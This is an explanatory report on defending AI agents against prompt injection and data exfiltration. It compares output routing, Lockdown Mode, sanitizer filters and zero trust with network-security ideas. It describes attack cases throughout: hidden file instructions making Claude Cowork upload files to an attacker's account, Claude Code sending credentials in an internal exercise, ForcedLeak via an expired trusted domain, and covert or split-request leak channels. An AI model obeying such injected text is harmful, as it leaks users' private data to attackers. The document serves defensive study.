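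Codex's cloud version cuts off internet access when the agent takes over from the setup scripts, unless the developer has allowed it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a ready-made list of about 70 domains that programmers commonly need. Developers can also restrict the agent to request types that normally only read data. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a request to read a page can still carry data in the URL.

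An incident with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, showed that a site's name doesn't identify a destination precisely enough. The list of permitted sites included Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to function. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the data through because the site was permitted. Anthropic now calls an entry on such a list a "capability grant", because it makes every function at that site available to the agent. The new proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, so the agent can't use someone else's account.

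The web version of Claude Code applies the same idea to GitHub. A proxy checks the content of each request, including whether a change is going to the branch the user configured, before attaching the real credential. This restricts changes to one branch of one project, rather than allowing them anywhere on a site where anyone can open an account.

Outbound limits also work when nothing about an instruction looks suspicious. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that mixed routine steps with an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound connections would have helped.

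### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode removes most outbound channels instead of judging each output. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI intends it for people who need unusual protection, such as executives and security teams. In this mode, browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. ChatGPT also can't fetch images from the web, download files, or use deep research or agent mode.

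These limits don't depend on the model recognising an attack, but an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* adds that the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex and that users can turn it off for a single chat.

Connected apps are the main remaining channel. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks app actions that conflict with its protections, which would probably stop Dana's assistant from answering her accountant. In larger organisations, administrators choose which actions to allow, and OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the effect:

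- Reading from a trusted app carries a medium risk, because it has no outside effect but may supply the data an attacker wants.
- Writing to a trusted app is riskier, even when only trusted people can see the result.
- OpenAI recommends against writing where a malicious person might see the result, and against any use of an untrusted app.

The same app might write a note in a user's private calendar and a comment on a document the user shares with clients, but only the comment reaches outsiders. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents all exfiltration, and mentions enabled apps and unforeseen combinations of features among the remaining risks.

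### The confinement problem

Even an output that passes every check can leak information. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be certain that the program passes none of it to its owner. The customer can see when the program produces wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

Dana is in the position of the customer. A model that has read a hostile email is like the untrusted program, and the email's author is like its owner. Lampson distinguished three kinds of channel:

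| Channel | Lampson's example | In Dana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the owner can read later | A note in a document that outsiders can open |
| Legitimate | The bill for the program's services, whose contents could encode data | The wording of a permitted reply, or the choice of a public web page |
| Covert | The program's effect on the speed of the computer, which another program can measure | The time at which a reply goes out |

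Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. He considered it impractical, and an assistant under this rule couldn't send email. His alternative, masking, lets the customer determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The customer could, for example, calculate the bill from published prices. Dana masks the words of a reply by approving its exact text, but she doesn't control its timing unless the application also sends it on a fixed schedule.

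An easier option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. A choice among *N* equally available outputs carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so if the assistant may send strangers only one of four fixed replies, each reply carries at most two bits. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, or about 27 bits. A free-text reply could contain the whole number, but a single fixed reply could at best narrow the possibilities to 25 million. Fourteen fixed replies could identify the number, so the application has to limit the total leakage over time as well as check each message. This calculation leaves out anything a stranger could learn from timing or from receiving no reply.

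OpenAI's link check has the same limit. Every address in the index is public, but an attacker who can see which ones the agent visits may learn something from the choice. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper, and suggests that preventing repeated visits to the same page would make such leaks harder. Rate limits do hinder an attacker. In the *Silent Egress* tests, splitting secret data across several requests could get it past checks that examined each request separately, but it cut the rate of successful leaks on a single attempt by 73%.

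Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably. Legitimate channels are probably harder to close in an agent. A bill can have a fixed format, but people use an assistant like Dana's because it can write a suitable reply to an unexpected question.

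Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Output routing can close or narrow the channels its designers know about, but it can't prove that no others exist. ReLeak found three in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

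## Comparisons with network security

Output routing uses some tools from network security, including proxies and lists of allowed servers. Vendors and researchers also borrow network security terms, offering "AI firewalls" or "zero trust" for agents. A network defence works for agents only if agents share the property that made it work for networks.

### Firewalls

*Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009) defines firewalls as devices or programs that control traffic between networks or hosts with different security postures. A firewall therefore stands at a trust boundary. The oldest kind, the packet filter, applies a set of rules to each packet, the small unit in which networks carry data. According to *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls* (Radack, 2009), packet filters check defined fields, such as the destination address, and don't analyse the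 packet's contents. The usual advice is to block everything that no rule expressly permits.

Packet filtering works because the header fields have fixed meanings, and the network acts on the same fields that the filter checks. If a rule blocks packets addressed to the payroll server, an attacker can't get one through by rewording its contents, and changing the address would send it somewhere else.

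Later firewalls examine more of the traffic. According to Radack, some track each connection, and others can recognise a forbidden type of email attachment or a program that uses a protocol incorrectly. These checks still mostly concern questions of format, which have definite answers.

Filtering is harder for an AI firewall than for a network firewall. OpenAI describes an AI firewall as an intermediary between the agent and the outside world that tries to classify inputs as prompt injections or ordinary text. An email corresponds to a packet, but no field in an email records whether it is an injection. The filter has to classify the email by its meaning, which is why OpenAI argues that recognising a good attack is as hard as recognising a lie.

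The best published case for these filters comes from Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. They put two language models between an agent and its tools:

1. The agent proposes a tool call. A model called the Minimizer sees the user's request, the tool's description and the proposed arguments, and removes any private data that the task doesn't need.
2. The tool runs with the remaining arguments.
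3. A model called the Sanitizer sees the result and the user's request, and removes anything that looks like an injected instruction.
4. The agent receives the cleaned result.

These are the results with GPT-4o on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| Injection detector | 41.49% | 21.14% | 7.95% |
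| Minimizer | 70.01% | 50.03% | 18.15% |
| Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0.00% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.41% | 58.59% | 0.00% |

Using the Sanitizer alone worked best. It stopped every attack, and the agent completed more tasks under attack than it did without a defence. Without attacks, the Sanitizer lowered the task completion rate by about nine percentage points, although the margins of error are wide enough that some of this drop could be chance. The Minimizer doesn't check for attacks, but it cut their success by more than two thirds, mainly by removing personal data that an attacker wanted the agent to send. It also removed data that the tasks needed.

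On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the Sanitizer reduced the attack success rate from 68.75% to 16.33%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to the benchmark, which counts any use of certain tools, even harmless use, as a successful attack.

The researchers argue that a simple defence does so well because the benchmarks' attacks are weak, and they don't conclude that filters have solved the problem. They also found bugs and flawed measures of success in the benchmarks. On a third benchmark, the supposedly enhanced attacks worked less often than the basic ones, probably because they looked too malicious. The researchers therefore propose a stronger, three-stage test that begins with standard injections, moves on to more deceptive ones, and ends with a model that keeps rewriting its attack in response to the defence. They say this test exposes failures that fixed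 attacks miss.

The Sanitizer has an advantage over the filters that OpenAI criticises because it has access to the user's request. If Dana wants a summary of a newsletter, an instruction to send email is clearly irrelevant to the task. But if she wants an answer sent to her accountant, his new address is relevant, and the Sanitizer would have no basis for removing it. Like other filters built from language models, it can also be deceived, so it works more like the reader agent in Trend Micro's OpenClaw experiment than like a packet filter.

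The comparison with packet filters fits tool calls much better than incoming text, because a tool call has defined fields. A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of a purchasing agent that may approve invoices only from registered vendors, only up to $50,000, and only with a person's agreement above $10,000. If an injection leads the agent to try to approve $1.2 million, ordinary code compares the amount with the limit and rejects the call. According to the commentary, this check requires a structured call. If the agent wrote "please approve the Acme invoice" instead, another model would have to interpret the sentence, and an attacker could try to influence that model too.

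Even a structured call contains only the fields its designer chose. A false invoice for $9,000 in the name of a registered vendor would satisfy all three rules.

### Intrusion detection and base rates

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer or network and raises an alarm when it detects a possible attack. The equivalent for an AI agent is a classifier that monitors incoming documents or tool calls. A problem for both may be that attacks are rare compared with ordinary events.

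In a hypothetical example, a company's agents read a million documents, ten of which are hostile. A classifier detects 99% of the hostile documents and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Hostile documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.9 | about 1,000 |
| No alarm | 0.1 | about 998,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |

About 1,010 documents set off the alarm and only about ten of them are hostile, so the chance that an alarm is real is 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000), or just under 1%. People who overlook how rare attacks are and expect most alarms to be real commit the base-rate fallacy.

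Even perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.98% to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the company would have to reduce false alarms from one in a thousand harmless documents to about one in a hundred thousand.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) reached nearly the same threshold for computer networks. He assumed a small site whose machines produced a million log records a day, with two daily intrusions that each affected ten records. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 records, about two thirds of the alarms would be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% would still be real. But with one false alarm per thousand records, only about 2% would be real at best, and Axelsson thought that at that rate nobody would care when the alarm went off.

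He acknowledged that his figures were assumptions, but the arithmetic has held up. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the problem remained and people still didn't clearly understand how low a false alarm rate had to be. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the same point about present-day networks, where a 1% rate can mean thousands of false alarms a day. It also describes the usual trade-off between systems that match known attacks, which are precise but miss new variants, and systems that flag unusual behaviour, which can catch new attacks but raise more false alarms.

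The absence of an alarm can also mislead. In the illustration, a document that sets off no alarm is almost certainly harmless, but that was already true before anyone checked it. The 99% detection rate also applies only to the attacks used to test the classifier, not to ones written to evade it.

For agents, the damage from false alarms depends on what happens to the flagged documents. If a security team has to read all 1,010, it may soon stop reading them carefully. If the application withholds them from the agent instead, nobody has to read them, and the agent loses one document in a thousand. That may be acceptable for web pages in a research task, but less so for Dana's mail, where the lost message might be from her accountant.

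A designer can also run the classifier at a point where attacks are less rare. Suppose only 1,000 of the million documents lead an agent to propose sending data to a new recipient, and these include all ten hostile ones. If the classifier checked only those cases with the same error rates, it would raise about ten true alarms and one false one. In practice it would probably do worse, because a legitimate request to write to a new recipient looks more like an attack than an ordinary newsletter does. But even if the false alarm rate were ten times higher, about half of the alarms would be real.

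### Segmentation and outbound filtering

Network segmentation divides a network into parts and limits which machines can connect between them. Radack describes internal firewalls that restrict access to an organisation's accounting and personnel networks. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* describes a finer version, micro-segmentation, in which a gateway protects each resource or small group of resources and grants access one request at a time. Outbound filtering similarly limits connections that leave the network.

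The computer or sandbox where an agent runs corresponds to a machine on the network, and the services that its tools use correspond to other segments. Network defences such as segmentation work because they allow or block a connection regardless of the reason for the request. This applies fully to agents because they run on ordinary computers, and a model that follows injected instructions can't make a router open a blocked connection.

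If the part of Dana's assistant that reads web pages runs where it can't reach her records service, it can't look up her account number, even when a hostile page manipulates it. An engineer can check this by trying to open the connection, which is much easier than estimating how a model will respond to every possible page. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers conventional controls well suited to an agent's execution environment and tool access, but less so to the model and the harness, whose failures are hard to predict. It adds that the same injection might do little in a tightly confined agent but cause data theft in one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

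These controls fail when data leaves through a service that the agent is allowed to use. Claude Cowork's sandbox permitted connections to Anthropic's own servers, so hidden instructions could make the agent send a user's files to an attacker's account. Salesforce's Agentforce had a similar weakness, ForcedLeak. According to O'Reilly, the researchers who found it noticed that a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted sites had expired, and they registered it for about five dollars. The controls treated the stolen records as ordinary traffic to a trusted site because the domain was still on the list, although Salesforce had meant to trust its former owner.

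Careful lists and timely renewals would not solve the problem for Dana's email. Her assistant reaches the accountant and the stranger through the same mail service, so both messages use the same permitted connection. A network filter could distinguish them only by reading them, and NIST notes that encryption may make much of the traffic on an organisation's network unreadable to such tools. The filter can then read only details such as the source and destination, which are identical here. The application therefore has to check the recipient before the message reaches the network.

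### Zero trust

Traditional networks concentrated their defences at the edge and largely trusted anyone inside, including attackers who had got in. NIST defines zero trust as a set of concepts for enforcing "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network treated as already compromised. John Kindervag coined the term at the research company Forrester, although the idea is older.

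In a zero trust system, a request goes through these steps:

1. A user or program asks for access to a resource, such as a database.
2. A policy engine considers who is asking, the condition of the device, and possibly other facts, such as the time and the requester's usual behaviour. A location inside the company's network earns no trust.
3. If the engine approves, an enforcement point opens a connection to that resource alone. Access to another resource needs another decision.

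NIST allows a requester to be a program, so Dana's assistant fits this scheme. The mail and records services are the resources, and the policy engine checks each of the assistant's requests.

Checking the device and the pattern of requests helps against stolen tokens. A thief who presents Dana's token from his own computer may fail the device check or make requests that don't match the assistant's usual ones. Tying the token to a key that the thief doesn't have makes it even harder for him to use. Such checks might also have limited the Salesloft Drift theft.

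Zero trust works against impostors because a valid identity is good evidence that a request is legitimate, but that evidence is much weaker for an agent. When a stranger's email leads an assistant to look up an account number, the assistant presents its own valid token from its usual computer and requests data it is allowed to access. The request correctly passes every check, so the stranger gets the number.

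NIST warns that an attacker with a personnel officer's valid credentials and computer may still be able to read the employee database. It also warns that an attacker might trick software that manages a network's security into doing something the attacker has no right to do. This second case is a confused deputy attack, and checking the software's identity more often doesn't help prevent it.

Checking the behaviour of Dana's assistant might expose the attack. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek's description of NIST's guidance, a policy engine can evaluate each request separately or take recent activity into account. Evaluating requests separately is faster but can miss an attack that stays within a user's permitted role. An engine that tracks past activity might detect that the assistant has never before sent financial data to a new address. But this is another form of intrusion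 detection, so rare attacks and frequent false alarms are a problem here too. Normal behaviour is also harder to define for an agent. The Frontier Model Forum observes that existing identity systems assume software that behaves predictably and acts for a single authenticated party, whereas a general-purpose agent may do something new on every request.

O'Reilly's commentary proposes extending zero trust from the agent's identity to its actions. The agent would request any dangerous permission separately for each action, a fixed rule would grant or refuse it, and the permission would then expire. A coding agent could read a document automatically but would need approval to query the company's data. This limits what a deceived agent can do, but the rule still has to distinguish a query the user wanted from one an attacker wanted.

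NIST explains zero trust with an airport comparison that also suits an agent's context. Passengers and staff pass a checkpoint and then mix in the boarding area, where everyone has the same level of trust. Because the checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, NIST advises making the trusted area as small as possible. Once a stranger's email is in an agent's context, it mixes with the user's request in much the same way. Giving separate models separate contexts makes the trusted area smaller.

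### Telephone signalling

Telephone networks mixed instructions with content long before AI agents did. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), Bruce Schneier recalls that in the 1960s, a caller could get free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone. A plastic whistle from a box of breakfast cereal produced the right note. The trick worked because the network used that tone as a control signal and carried it on the same channel as callers' voices.

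The tone signalled to the equipment at the far end of a long-distance line that the call was over and the line was free, but the caller's local exchange received no such signal, so it kept him connected (Flory, 1990, *The great blue box phone frauds*). AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but Schneier argues that no such measure could stop this kind of fraud in general while voices and commands shared a channel.

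The lasting fix was to send control signals between exchanges over a separate data link. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Ritchie and Menard, 1978) reports that the first such link in the new American system opened in May 1976, between Madison and Chicago. After that change, callers could not control the switching equipment by whistling, because it no longer took commands from the voice channel.

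Fraud was only one reason for the change. Ritchie and Menard also complain that the old signals were slow, expensive, open to interference and too few for new services. A call that crossed several links could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect. According to Flory, the telephone industry had rejected separate signalling in the 1950s as too costly and difficult. It became attractive when electronic exchanges began to replace older equipment. The fix therefore depended on a much larger rebuilding of the network, though security people often describe it simply as fixing a vulnerability.

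In the comparison between agents and telephone networks, outside text corresponds to the caller's voice, instructions to the control tones, and the model to the switch. Moving the control signals to a separate channel worked for telephones because a switch doesn't need to understand the conversation. It needs a number to connect the call, and nothing the callers say afterwards has to change the route.

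Dana's assistant doesn't have that property, because her accountant's words have to determine which record it looks up. The assistant is more like a human operator who listens to each caller and decides what to connect. A telephone company couldn't have protected that operator from deceptive callers by stopping her from hearing them. Schneier similarly says that the influence of data on a model's behaviour is useful but also makes prompt injection possible.

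Agents can still use part of this fix. In plan-then-execute and dual-model designs, Dana can choose the action and the recipient before the model reads any outside text, much as a caller dials before speaking. CaMeL, for example, turns the user's request into a program before it reads outside data. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as much text. No injection succeeded within the kinds of attack it was designed to stop. The drop in completed tasks is fairly small, at least on a benchmark where the user's request usually determines the steps.

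Tasks are harder to secure when outside text should determine what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of reading an email and adding it to the calendar if it is a meeting request. Current systems often ask the user to approve such actions, but this takes time and the attacker can try to deceive the user. Nobody has a general account of which of these tasks an agent can do securely, which Narisetty and colleagues consider the field's deepest open problem.

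However, approvals, permissions and credentials can always use a separate channel. If Dana approves messages by pressing a button in the application, an email claiming she has approved one should have no effect, because the runtime monitor never processes that claim, even if it misleads the model.

### Lateral movement

An attacker who has broken into one computer on a network often uses it to reach others. Security engineers call this lateral movement, and NIST says it is unhindered in a network protected only at its edge. The attacker may find passwords on the first machine, or exploit services that accept connections from any machine inside the network.

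The equivalent between agents would be hostile text that one agent passes to another in a message, a shared document or a common memory. The Frontier Model Forum warns that injections can spread across agents in this way and reappear later, but it reports no experiment. Agentic programs often pass one model's output to another, so there are enough connections for injections to spread.

Two of the experiments on privilege separation provide some evidence about whether prompt injections spread between agents, although they were designed to test defences rather than measure spread. In Trend Micro's OpenClaw test and the adaptive test of Twin Agent, hostile text usually crossed from one agent to the other, but the second agent rarely or never obeyed it. The designs limited what could cross, so agents that exchange unrestricted text might do worse.

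Injected text keeps spreading only if each deceived agent deceives, on average, more than one other. Suppose, for illustration, that every deceived agent passes the text to five others, and 4.7% of them obey it, the rate in the Twin Agent test. Each deceived agent then deceives about 0.24 others, and the attack dies out. If 30% obeyed, each would deceive 1.5 others, and the attack would grow. The real rate could vary greatly between agents. If many agents run the same model on similar tasks, text that deceives one of them is more likely to deceive the rest.

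An attacker doesn't need to spread widely. On a network he usually wants one valuable machine, and with agents he may need only one step, from an agent that reads strangers' mail to one that can make payments. He has to log in to the next machine on a network or exploit a flaw in it, but an agent can ask another agent to do something, and the second agent uses its own permissions. A zero-trust check of the sender's identity would pass, because the request really did come from the first agent.

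The network remedy of limiting what each machine can reach also works for agents, because an agent that can't contact a payment agent can't pass anything to it. When two agents must communicate, fixed fields leave less room for instructions than free text. An administrator can recover a compromised computer by wiping it and reinstalling its software, but a new copy of an agent may read the same hostile text from shared memory and be compromised again. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an agent can keep acting on corrupt information in its memory long after the original source is gone.

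| Comparison | What transfers | What transfers in part | What misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Rules on the defined fields of a tool call, with everything else blocked | Filters that judge the meaning of text, which stop many known attacks | Expecting such a filter to be as definite as a packet filter |
| Intrusion detection | The arithmetic of base rates | Alarms, where attacks are less rare or the response is cheap | Taking a high detection rate to mean that most alarms are real |
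| Segmentation and outbound filtering | Blocking connections that the task doesn't need | Lists of permitted services, which don't control how the agent uses each service | Treating a permitted service as a single trusted recipient |
| Zero trust | Checking every request, wherever it comes from | Looking for unusual requests from a valid agent | Treating a valid identity as proof that the user wanted the action |
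| Separate telephone signalling | Keeping approvals, permissions and credentials out of the model's context | Choosing actions and recipients before the model reads outside text | Expecting to remove all influence of outside text on what the agent does |
| Lateral movement | Limiting which agents and services each agent can reach | The picture of an attack spreading, since text crosses more easily than obedience | Assuming that the attacker has to break into the second agent |
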